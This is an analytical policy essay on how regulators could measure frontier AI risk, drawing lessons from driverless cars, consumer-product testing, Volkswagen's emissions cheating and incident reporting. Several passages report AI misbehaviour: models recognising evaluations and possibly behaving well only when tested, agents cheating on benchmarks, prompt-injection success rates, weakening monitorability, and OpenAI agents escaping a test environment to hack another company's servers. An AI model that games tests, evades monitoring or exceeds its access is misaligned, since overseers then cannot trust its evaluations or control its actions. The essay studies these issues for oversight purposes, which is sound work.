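The absence of a catastrophe so far rules out only very high levels of risk. Suppose a regulator wants to show that each frontier model has an annual catastrophe risk below 1 in 1,000. That target is not especially strict, since ten models at that level of risk would produce about one catastrophe a century. If no catastrophe occurs in n model-years, the 95% upper bound on annual risk per model is about 3/n. Meeting the target from experience alone would therefore take about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe, or 300 years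 with ten models. Three such years with ten models provide 30 model-years, which puts the upper bound at about 1 in 10 per model per year.

### The same problem with driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for automated vehicles, estimating how far a company would have to test-drive its cars to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The table gives the distance needed for 95% confidence, and how long a fleet of 100 cars would take to cover it, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

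| Event (human rate per 100 million miles) | To show a rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | To measure the rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | To show a rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (1.09) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
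| Reported injuries (77) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes (190) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The 275 million miles in the top row comes from applying the rule of three again, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Testers could check the crash rate within about a month, but checking the death rate would take more than a decade, even if nobody died. Safety takes longer to measure in safer cars because they fail less often.

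Ten years later, Waymo has driven far enough to test part of this. It reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers in the same areas (Waymo, 2026). By the company's figures, it had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. A difference this large takes far fewer miles to detect than the 20% improvement in Kalra and Paddock's example. But Waymo does not yet publish a separate result for fatal crashes, because it has not driven enough miles for statistical significance.

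Quartz (2026) reports that critics want more independent evaluation because much of the data comes from Waymo or from studies done with the company. Some outside evidence comes from IIHS, a research body funded by car insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million miles.

Waymo's record supports the method, but regulators could let the evidence build up on public roads only because each failure would be one crash. They can't let AI developers gather evidence about catastrophic failures in the same way.

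### Why the trials are not independent

These calculations assume independent trials with the same probability of failure, and frontier models violate both assumptions. Suppose the 30,000 test conversations consist of 300 prompts run 100 times each. If the model responds to a given prompt in much the same way every time, the testers have closer to 300 trials, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

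The mix of users also matters. In a discussion of the RAND figures on a system-safety mailing list, Thomas (2016) pointed out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* that the comparison holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human driving. Likewise, a sample of ordinary conversations, most of them about homework and recipes, is very weak evidence about what a determined attacker could get from a model. Attackers do not choose prompts at random, and once one finds a prompt that works, the chance that the model fails again on the next attempt may be close to 100%.

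Different models can also fail together. Developers train on overlapping data with similar methods, so a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat several others on the same day. Ten models running for one year therefore provide less evidence than ten independent model-years would.

Frontier models also change from year to year. Waymo pools the miles its cars drove on different versions of its software, and defends this by noting that researchers do the same when they study automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable when each version does the same job. But a new frontier model may be dangerous because it can do things its predecessors could not, so their clean record is weak evidence that it is safe.

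In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later post on the same mailing list, a reliability researcher makes the fair objection to the whole approach that nobody starts from total ignorance. Companies take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so it is more realistic to ask how much safe driving adds to the confidence they already had. But the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that the resulting confidence depends heavily on how confident the companies were beforehand.

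Suppose a regulator is 90% sure that a model poses no catastrophic risk and thinks there is a 10% chance that its risk of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 100 per year. After ten years without a catastrophe, Bayes' rule lowers that 10% only to about 9%. After 100 such years, it is still about 4%. Nearly all of the regulator's confidence therefore has to come from other evidence, such as an understanding of how the model works or tests of the safeguards around it.

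### When do borrowed rules fail?

Scholars have studied borrowed rules for decades, mostly when one country copies another. Dolowitz and Marsh (2000), in *Learning from abroad*, describe policy transfer as using knowledge of policies, institutions or ideas from one political setting to develop them in another. Stone (2017), in *The Transfer of Policy Failure*, sets out Dolowitz and Marsh's three reasons why transfer goes wrong.

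Uninformed transfer means copying a policy without knowing enough about whether and why it worked. Stone's example is performance-related pay, which the US federal government adopted from business in 1978. Researchers have judged it largely unsuccessful there, but governments in Europe and Australia adopted it anyway. A legislature takes a similar risk if it requires AI audits simply because other industries have auditors, without asking how often those auditors find anything.

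A policy transfer is incomplete when the borrower leaves out something the policy needs. Stone describes how the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank pressed countries to privatise state companies when many of those countries lacked the property rights and legal institutions that privatisation relies on. Illinois's audit rule has a similar gap because it borrows the outside check but has no public safety standard like the one for car seats.

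A rule can also be complete and well understood but wrong for its new setting, which Dolowitz and Marsh call inappropriate transfer. For example, US vehicle standards do not address automated driving systems, so a driverless car could comply with every one of them and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall" (Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar, 2020). A frontier AI regulator that waited for consumer complaints before investigating would be making the same mistake.

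The best statistical evidence on borrowed law comes from comparing whole legal systems. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) compared 49 countries, ten that had developed their own legal order and 39 that had received theirs from abroad. They called a borrower "receptive" if it had adapted the law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. The 28 unreceptive borrowers scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on an index of how well legal institutions worked, after adjusting for the type of law and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Receptive borrowers did about as well as the countries that had developed their own law.

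Colombia and Japan took different degrees of care when they borrowed foreign law. Colombia copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. It dropped a rule that required state approval for new corporations, apparently without considering the effects, then brought the rule back late in the century, after most other countries had relaxed it. Japan spent years comparing French and German law, settled mainly on the German model for its civil code, and left room for local custom.

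Berkowitz and colleagues think adaptation matters because a law works only if people use it and want institutions to enforce it. Parents and retailers want safe toys, so they have reason to want toy-safety rules enforced. The people an AI catastrophe would harm don't know in advance that they will be victims, so they are unlikely to press for better audits. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create that pressure by requiring audits of the AI developers they buy from and settling which AI risks insurance policies must cover.

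This evidence is about courts and contracts in whole countries, and the researchers had to judge for themselves which countries were receptive to the rules they borrowed. It supports a general preference for adapting rules over copying them, but it isn't enough to predict how an Illinois audit will turn out.

Stone is wary of sorting transfers into successes and failures, since governments usually adapt what they borrow through trial and error. Trial and error is sensible for much of AI law. Illinois can try a redaction rule, find that it hides too much and tighten it the following year. But regulators have to confine their trials to the paperwork and the tests, because a catastrophe does far too much harm to be a way of learning. Kalra and Paddock recommended something similar for driverless cars, with rules that require pilot studies and scheduled reviews from the start so that regulators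 can revise the rules as the evidence comes in.

### Counting precursors instead of disasters

Aviation and nuclear regulators also deal with disasters too rare for their rates to be measured directly, and they manage reasonably well. Under guidance for certifying large airliners, any catastrophic failure of a system should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Test flights could show this only after 3 billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and show that several would have to fail together before the aircraft was lost.

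Nuclear regulators also study precursors, the smaller failures that could have led to a disaster. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling. Nobody was hurt. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence melted part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A count of meltdowns would have left out the Davis-Besse event, although it contained most of the information that operators needed to prevent the second accident.

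In the mailing-list post Thomas was replying to, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Bishop suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which would cut the distance needed to roughly a million miles. Seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars will still have them.

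The same approach, testing each layer separately, can make AI safeguards easier to measure. Suppose an attacker has to get past the model's own refusals, then a filter on its answers, and then staff who watch for suspicious accounts. If each layer misses one attempt in ten and they fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. Under the formula that Kalra and Paddock used, testers need to see about 96 failures to estimate a failure rate to within 20%. That takes about 960 attempts per layer, or 2,880 for all three, compared with 96,000 on the whole system.

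Multiplying the layers' failure rates works only if the layers fail independently, so the analysis has to include ways around them. A thief who runs stolen weights on private hardware can train away the refusals and bypasses the filter and the staff. If the chance of such a theft is 1 in 100 per year, it matters more than anything the testers measured, and even a million attempts on the filter would not reveal it.

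Bishop's argument also assumes that existing safeguards stay in place. The world has been protected from biological weapons partly because making one takes rare skills, so most people who might want to try have got nowhere. A model that supplies those skills removes that protection, which nobody designed and few people think of as a safeguard. The past ratio of attempts to disasters would then be a poor guide to the future.

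Developers could still count useful precursors, such as attempts to steal weights, partial weapons instructions that got past a filter, and cases where a model switched off its own monitoring, though they might not report them to anyone. Reactor engineers understand fairly completely how a stuck valve leads to a meltdown, but nobody has a comparable understanding of how people might lose control of an AI system. A rising count would therefore be a good reason to worry, but a low count would be much weaker evidence of safety.

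### Frontier harms that resemble consumer harms

Consumer-safety tools fit some risks from frontier models, and manipulation of users is probably the clearest example. Kolt suggests that systems that talk with millions of people could subtly shift their values or even influence elections, and cites research in which more powerful models were more likely to reinforce a user's existing preferences. The people affected are users, and the harm is spread over many conversations that a company can sample. If a chatbot manipulated people in 1 conversation out of 500, a random sample of 30,000 would contain about 60 cases.

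Complaints would be less useful for detecting manipulation by chatbots than for detecting faulty toys, because people who have been manipulated often don't realise it. Researchers would have to look for the harm, for example by comparing what people believe before and after they use a chatbot. They would also need to agree on where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, which is harder than deciding whether a part broke.

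The American frontier laws mostly leave out small harms spread across many people, since they define catastrophic risk by the damage from one incident. A model could slightly harm ten million people in separate conversations and stay below the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries each time.

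## Does mandatory testing work, and can it find dangerous capabilities?

Mandatory testing works reasonably well when the hazard is known, a laboratory can measure it, and the product behaves in the laboratory as it does at home. Even then, the evidence from consumer products that it works is thinner than one might expect. Frontier models often behave differently in testing than in use. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but is much worse at showing that it lacks one.

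### Children's products after 2008

In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys in the United States, many of them for lead paint. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which created the requirement for outside testing of children's products. The Act also cut the limit on lead in paint from 600 parts per million to 90 and required the CPSC to write mandatory standards for infant products such as cribs and walkers.

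By the CPSC's count, toy recalls fell from 172 in fiscal year 2008 to 34 in 2011, and recalls for lead fell from 19 to 4. Over about the same period, its estimate of toy-related injuries treated in emergency rooms rose from roughly 235,000 a year to 262,000. Neither trend is much evidence for or against testing. Recalls depend on how hard the agency looks, and the injury count includes children who fell off scooters but misses most lead poisoning, which does its damage slowly. The CPSC also postponed much of the outside testing until the end of 2011, so most of the fall in recalls came before that testing was compulsory.

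Baby walkers provide somewhat better evidence. In a 2018 paper in *Pediatrics*, Sims and colleagues used a national sample of emergency rooms to estimate walker injuries among children under 15 months. Injuries fell from 20,650 in 1990 to 3,201 in 2003, while the only standard was voluntary. A mandatory standard under the 2008 Act followed in 2010, and average yearly injuries were 22.7% lower in the four years after it than in the four years before.

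This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and the researchers thought that falling use of walkers might explain part of the drop. The stricter standard and the outside test also took effect together, so the 22.7% drop can't be attributed to the test alone. The CPSC phased in outside testing product by product, so a better study would compare products that became subject to it on different dates.

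### Crash ratings

Crash ratings have stronger evidence behind them, although they are not a mandate in the same sense, because a company may sell a car with a poor rating if it meets the minimum standards. NHTSA crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings, and IIHS, the insurers' research body, runs its own tests.

In a 1994 study of head-on collisions between cars with good and poor scores, NHTSA statistician Charles Kahane found that the driver of the better-scoring car had a 20–25% lower risk of dying, after adjustment for differences such as the cars' weight. The design is good because both drivers were in the same crash. Lie and Tingvall's 2002 study used a similar method on Swedish collisions. It found about 30% less risk of serious or fatal injury in cars with three or four stars in European crash tests than in cars with two stars or no rating, but no such difference for minor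 injuries. In 2011, Teoh and Lund of IIHS found that drivers of vehicles rated "good" for side impacts were 70% less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of vehicles rated "poor".

These studies show that the tests measure something that matters on the road. They are weaker evidence that publishing the ratings made cars safer, since regulation and technology were improving over the same years. In the side-impact study, careful drivers may also have chosen the better-rated cars.

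Carmakers do respond to safety ratings, but sometimes they improve only what is tested. In 2012 IIHS introduced a crash test that strikes a narrow strip at the front of the car on the driver's side. Four years later it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one performed well enough to earn a good rating on that side too.

### Volkswagen

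Volkswagen went further and built cars that behaved differently under test. In the United States it sold about 480,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015 with software that tracked steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. Steering helped the software recognize a test because nobody steers a car on a laboratory rig, even though its wheels are turning. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls properly. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

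Road tests led to the discovery of Volkswagen's test-detecting software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Passat by a factor of 5 to 20. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update. It admitted using the test-detecting software in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to certify its next models. Neither a stricter limit nor a more independent laboratory would have exposed the software, since it would still have detected the laboratory test. The European Union has since added an on-road test to the laboratory one.

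Makers of diesel truck engines had already settled a similar case with the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1998, but the standard test for cars remained a fixed, published routine.

### A child-safety test of ChatGPT

*ChatGPT for Teens*, a study Common Sense Media published in October 2026, illustrates how much harder a chatbot is to test than a booster seat. OpenAI's teen mode, launched on August 18, combines settings, filters and interface features for users aged 13 to 17. A parent who links an account to the teen's can receive an alert when OpenAI's systems flag a high-risk conversation.

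Testers posing as teenagers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT suggested a hotline, a medical or mental-health professional or a general medical resource in 77% of these cases before the launch and 74% after. The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged talking to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

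The three-point fall amounts to about six prompts, which could easily be chance. The fall in hotlines is about 20 prompts and less likely to be chance, but Common Sense acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen mode may not be the cause. ChatGPT more clearly fell short of the testers' own pass mark, which required a crisis resource in at least 95% of the cases that needed one, for each of five severe harms. It missed that mark on three of them, and for suicide and self-harm it reached 88% in both rounds.

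Some of ChatGPT's protections worked. It refused explicit sexual roleplay, generally did not supply self-harm methods, and gave crisis answers that clinicians often judged sound. Common Sense still rated it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, because the rating is based on the severity and likelihood of each harm rather than an average.

The finding that drew the most attention concerned parental alerts, which the testers examined in two ways. First, they created more than a dozen free accounts and linked each to a parent's account before starting any conversation. They then posed as four invented teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, for fixed periods ranging from under five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert, even though every conversation contained explicit disclosures.

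The second source of evidence was the main set of crisis prompts, which testers ran over several weeks. It produced four alerts. Before the launch, testers ran 990 prompts in total on one account, and 541 of them warranted a crisis resource. That account produced two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers ran 450 prompts on another account, which produced two more alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic.

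Common Sense concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a disclosure is. OpenAI argued in the *Los Angeles Times* report *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations* that most of the testing may have begun and ended before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI had told Common Sense that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and it has since added this to its help pages. Common Sense checked its records, found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its interpretation.

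OpenAI's objection is serious, but it can't explain the silence on accounts that had been linked for longer. The study doesn't report how many of these there were, so it is unclear how much of the finding still holds. The delay is also a problem in itself, because a parent who links the accounts during a bad evening probably expects the link to work that evening.

Common Sense's own explanation is also uncertain. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations, but they were also paid accounts and had been linked for much longer. Any of these differences might matter. Testers could find out by changing one at a time, for example by linking a new free account, waiting a day and then making a single explicit disclosure.

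Neither side is neutral. Common Sense sponsored Adam's Law, which OpenAI endorsed. Industry, including the OpenAI Foundation, partly funds the institute within Common Sense that ran the tests. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the study found that ChatGPT failed tests tied to three of the law's requirements: crisis referrals, parental alerts and age assurance.

### What a test standard would have to fix

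Much of this dispute comes from the lack of a standard. The car-seat rule specifies the dummy, the sled and the injury limits, so a maker who dislikes the result can't easily blame the set-up. Such a rule is harder to write for chatbots because, as Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) points out, they have no stock of content to screen and their answers vary with the input. The article calls duties to test them "underspecified". The ChatGPT study suggests at least four things a usable standard would have to specify.

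A standard would first have to specify each test account's age, price tier and history, and how long it has been linked to a parent. It would also have to cover children who lie about their age. Common Sense's testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over a week about middle-school homework, locker combinations and puberty. OpenAI says it can estimate a user's age from this sort of evidence, but none of the accounts moved into the teen mode, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A test that used only honestly registered accounts would have missed this failure.

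Short tests make chatbots look better than they are. Common Sense Media's earlier *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that models often answered a single clear mental-health prompt well but got much worse over a long conversation. "Long" also needs a definition. In the 2026 tests, reminders to take a break appeared only twice, both times in single chats of more than 150 messages. Testers who spread close to 400 prompts over several chats in three-hour sessions saw none, though a parent would presumably count each session as three hours of use.

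The version of an AI product being tested is harder to identify than that of a car seat. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on August 18 but did not switch them on until September 10, by Common Sense's account, so a test in late August would have run without them. A standard would need to require testers to record the date, the model and the active features, and to specify which changes require a new test.

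Scoring should penalize false alarms as well as missed cases. The clinicians judged that none of the 30 prompts about ADHD called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT supplied one for 27 of them. If testers count only missed referrals, a company can get a perfect score by attaching a hotline number to every answer, and teenagers will learn to ignore it. Testers also need to measure how well different scorers agree, which Common Sense did not do. The pass mark should specify a sample size too, because by the rule of three, even 60 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate just under 5%.

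Adam's Law, understandably for a first attempt, leaves most of these choices to the operator and its auditor. As a result, two auditors could test the same chatbot in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about its alerts.

### Looking for the most a model can do

Child-safety testers check how a product behaves when people use it in foreseeable ways, while testers of dangerous capabilities try to find the most a model could do for someone skilled and persistent. They give the model tools, vary the instructions and let it try repeatedly, a process called elicitation. In cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, the model has to break through the defences of a simulated computer system, within set rules, to find a hidden string of letters and numbers.

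A model that finds the string has some hacking ability. One that fails may lack the ability or may have refused, or the testers may have used poor tools or stopped too early. Counting refusals as failures can make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI counts them as successes, which gives a cautious upper limit on what the model can do but can make a model that refuses often look more capable than it is. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong post that quotes the company's explanation, suggests that the few large jumps in that model's biology scores are artefacts of this adjustment.

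Eliciting a model's dangerous capabilities well takes time and specialists. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of its assessment of AI companies, lists at least nine outside groups that tested for one developer, with separate specialists for biology, hacking and deceptive behaviour. The longest continuous access any outside group had before release was between two and three weeks, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

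Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a recent case in which OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning of its models only with other OpenAI models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. OpenAI may have had security reasons, but a regulator that wanted to compare results across companies could not accept such a condition from each of them.

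There is no agreed pass mark, which is a deeper problem. Some developers avoid it by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, they infer that the new model poses less risk if it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks. This is sensible for a smaller model, but it doesn't help with the most capable model yet, which worries regulators most.

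Otherwise developers write their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model reaches the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. People could disagree about how many systems count as "many".

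Reaching the threshold does not stop a release, either. OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol met the Critical level, and released them in November 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, according to passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A car seat that fails its test is illegal to sell, but a model that reaches a danger threshold can still be released with added safeguards, so public safety depends on a further judgement about whether those safeguards are enough.

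The company makes that judgement as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concludes that developers keep discretion at the key decision points and that most have no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions. More benchmarks would not necessarily fix this. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. They want researchers to identify what benchmarks can't measure and to express results as probabilities, roughly as engineers in older safety fields already do.

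### When a model recognises the test

Frontier models increasingly show signs of evaluation awareness, meaning they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its GPT-6 Astra samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast, a trade publication.

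A regulator most needs to know whether awareness of being tested differs between tests and real use. Exame describes a November study in which OpenAI examined this in six models. Depending on the model, a written suspicion of being tested appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of a sample of real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Evaluation awareness only partly resembles the Volkswagen case. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but models can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because their training text includes descriptions of AI tests and many tests look artificial. A model can also suspect a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise, so a high rate of suspicion does not imply an equally high rate of cheating.

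If suspicion does change behaviour, though, the error can be large. Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of test runs and always behaves well when it does. If testers see misbehaviour in 1% of all runs, the model must be misbehaving in 5% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real sessions, then at that same rate it would misbehave in 4.5% of all real sessions, more than four times what the testers measured. If it suspected a test in every test run, the testers would see no misbehaviour and couldn't calculate the true rate from their results.

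Test results that reveal a danger are more trustworthy than reassuring ones. A model can't fake the ability to break into a server, so a high score on a hacking test is real unless the answers leaked, but a low score might mean that the model held back. Similarly, if testers catch misconduct, it happened, but a model with a clean record might have behaved well only because it was being tested.

Researchers mostly detect evaluation awareness by reading the model's written reasoning, and that method may be becoming less useful. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. The report is about oversight in general rather than evaluation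 awareness, but if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, a smaller share of their suspicions about being tested will appear in the text researchers read. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra was already often aware of tests without saying so.

Engineers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars in ordinary use, and AI developers can similarly monitor their models in use. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits its tests, and describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use the model with tools. Regulators could require such monitoring for every frontier model. But it can begin only once people are using the model, which may be too late to prevent the worst harms. Developers can also make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from real tasks, though they will probably have to keep doing so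 as models improve.

### Ratings for AI models

In early December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker that resembles crash ratings and covers 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. The rates were much higher for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

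Differences this large are useful to a buyer, and embarrassment might push the worst performers to improve, as it did with cars. But the ranking changes with the hazard, which a single star rating would hide. Two Gemini 4 models did best on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for an Nvidia model, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

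Rival testers also get different numbers. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, Gemini 75% and Grok 78% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Both testers found that Claude cheats far less than Grok, but they report different rates for both models, probably because they use different tasks and count different things as cheating.

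Crash ratings gained credibility when researchers compared them with road deaths. Nobody has yet done the same for AI ratings by checking whether companies that use a model with a low cheating score have fewer incidents. Evaluation awareness makes that check more urgent, because GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the best cheating score at 0.8%, shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. Its score may therefore be a weaker guide to its behaviour in real work than a crash rating is to the outcome of a real crash, though this doesn't mean that it cheats more outside the tests.

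IIHS is also more independent of the companies it rates than Gray Swan is. The insurers who fund IIHS pay out when cars crash, so they want the ratings to be accurate. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also sells evaluations to the companies it rates. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings they can cite when they release a model. Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model still came last on prompt injection, which is weak evidence that the partnership didn't bias the results in its favor.

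### Tests that would break the law

Some tests are illegal to run. In the United Kingdom it is a crime to make an indecent image of a child, including with AI, and a tester who checks whether a model will produce one risks committing that crime. Developers and charities have therefore had to wait until abusers make such images with a model, then try to remove them.

On November 12, 2025, the British government proposed an exception in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether a model's safeguards hold, under conditions meant to keep the material secure. It also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

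The bill was still in the House of Lords in early 2026. Passing it would not make any test legal until ministers set the conditions and designate the testers. Anyone planning to rely on the exception would need to check the statute book for both steps.

The proposal gives testers permission but doesn't require developers to use them. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed it but argued that testing should be compulsory. The charity has a point, because careless developers are the least likely to invite an authorised tester.

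The design could work for other tests that put honest testers at legal risk. Someone who checks whether a model can break into real computer systems may violate hacking laws, and a biologist who checks a model's advice on pathogens may be subject to rules on dangerous materials. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar protections, which they call targeted safe harbours, for researchers and auditors who follow established good practice. A government could name the testers, list the acts they may perform and require them to store or destroy the results safely.

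But legal protection does not make a test physically safe. Much of the harm from abuse imagery lies in the image itself, so secure storage and deletion contain most of it. A hacking test can affect people who never agreed to take part, as happened when OpenAI's agents left a test environment in July 2026. A working recipe for a pathogen remains dangerous for as long as anyone remembers it. For hacking and pathogen tests, an authorised tester would need containment rules at least as detailed as the legal exemption, and an inspector with the expertise to check them.

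## Does incident reporting work when the worst events are rare?

Incident reporting is good at revealing recurring harms, even when most cases go unreported. It can also help prevent rare disasters, but only if people report near misses and somebody acts on the reports in time. The American frontier laws mostly require reports only after somebody has been hurt. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. California's reporting law was already in force, but the state said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

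### From event to lesson

A reporting system needs rules for what counts as an incident, who must report it and how soon, who receives and investigates the report, and how other companies learn from it. Three older American systems and the new Illinois law, SB 315, differ on these points.

| | Medical devices | Aviation near misses | Automated vehicles | Frontier AI in Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
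| What counts | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again | Unsafe events and conditions short of an accident | Certain crashes in which the system was on within 30 seconds of impact | Four kinds of critical safety incident, most of which require injury or catastrophic harm |
| Who reports | Manufacturers and hospitals must | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew may | Companies named in a federal order must | Frontier developers must; the public may |
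| How soon | 30 days for most manufacturer reports | 10 days, to qualify for protection from penalties | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for some others | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| To whom | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | NASA, which does not license pilots | NHTSA | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| Who investigates | The manufacturer, with FDA oversight | NASA analysts, who may call the reporter | NHTSA | The two state offices "review" each report |
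| How lessons return | Public database, recalls | Alerts, a newsletter, a public database without names | Public data, recalls | A yearly summary for the governor and legislature, from 2029 |

Illinois collects incident reports quickly but shares the information slowly. The law passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires a developer to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer may amend the report later, but it isn't required to do so or to find the cause. The two offices may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the list doesn't include other AI developers, who may be about to make the same mistake. The first yearly summary, with details anonymised and combined, is due by January 2029, so an incident in early 2027 could take almost two years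 to appear in one.

### What doctors and manufacturers leave out

Drug regulators have relied for decades on doctors to report side effects, but doctors don't report most of the ones they see. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies from 12 countries found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Even in studies of specific, serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

Incident reporting can still work when the worst events are rare, because a widely used drug or vaccine gives doctors many chances to notice a problem. In 1999 US health officials advised doctors to stop giving a new rotavirus vaccine after only 15 reports of a type of bowel blockage in babies. Later studies confirmed the risk, which was roughly 1 in 10,000.

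Suppose each harmful event has a 6% chance of being reported, independently of the others. The chance that a regulator hears of at least one of n events is then 1 − 0.94^n, which is about 95% for 50 events but only 17% for three. A regulator could therefore tolerate this reporting rate for a common side effect, but would probably hear of none of the few near misses that might come before an AI catastrophe.

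A frontier developer should report incidents better than a busy doctor, since it can record everything its models do. But medical-device makers also have legal duties and compliance staff, and their reporting record is mixed. In a 2025 *BMJ* study, Everhart and colleagues examined about 4.4 million manufacturer reports to the FDA. About 71% arrived within the 30 days allowed, 9% took more than six months, and many of the rest lacked usable dates.

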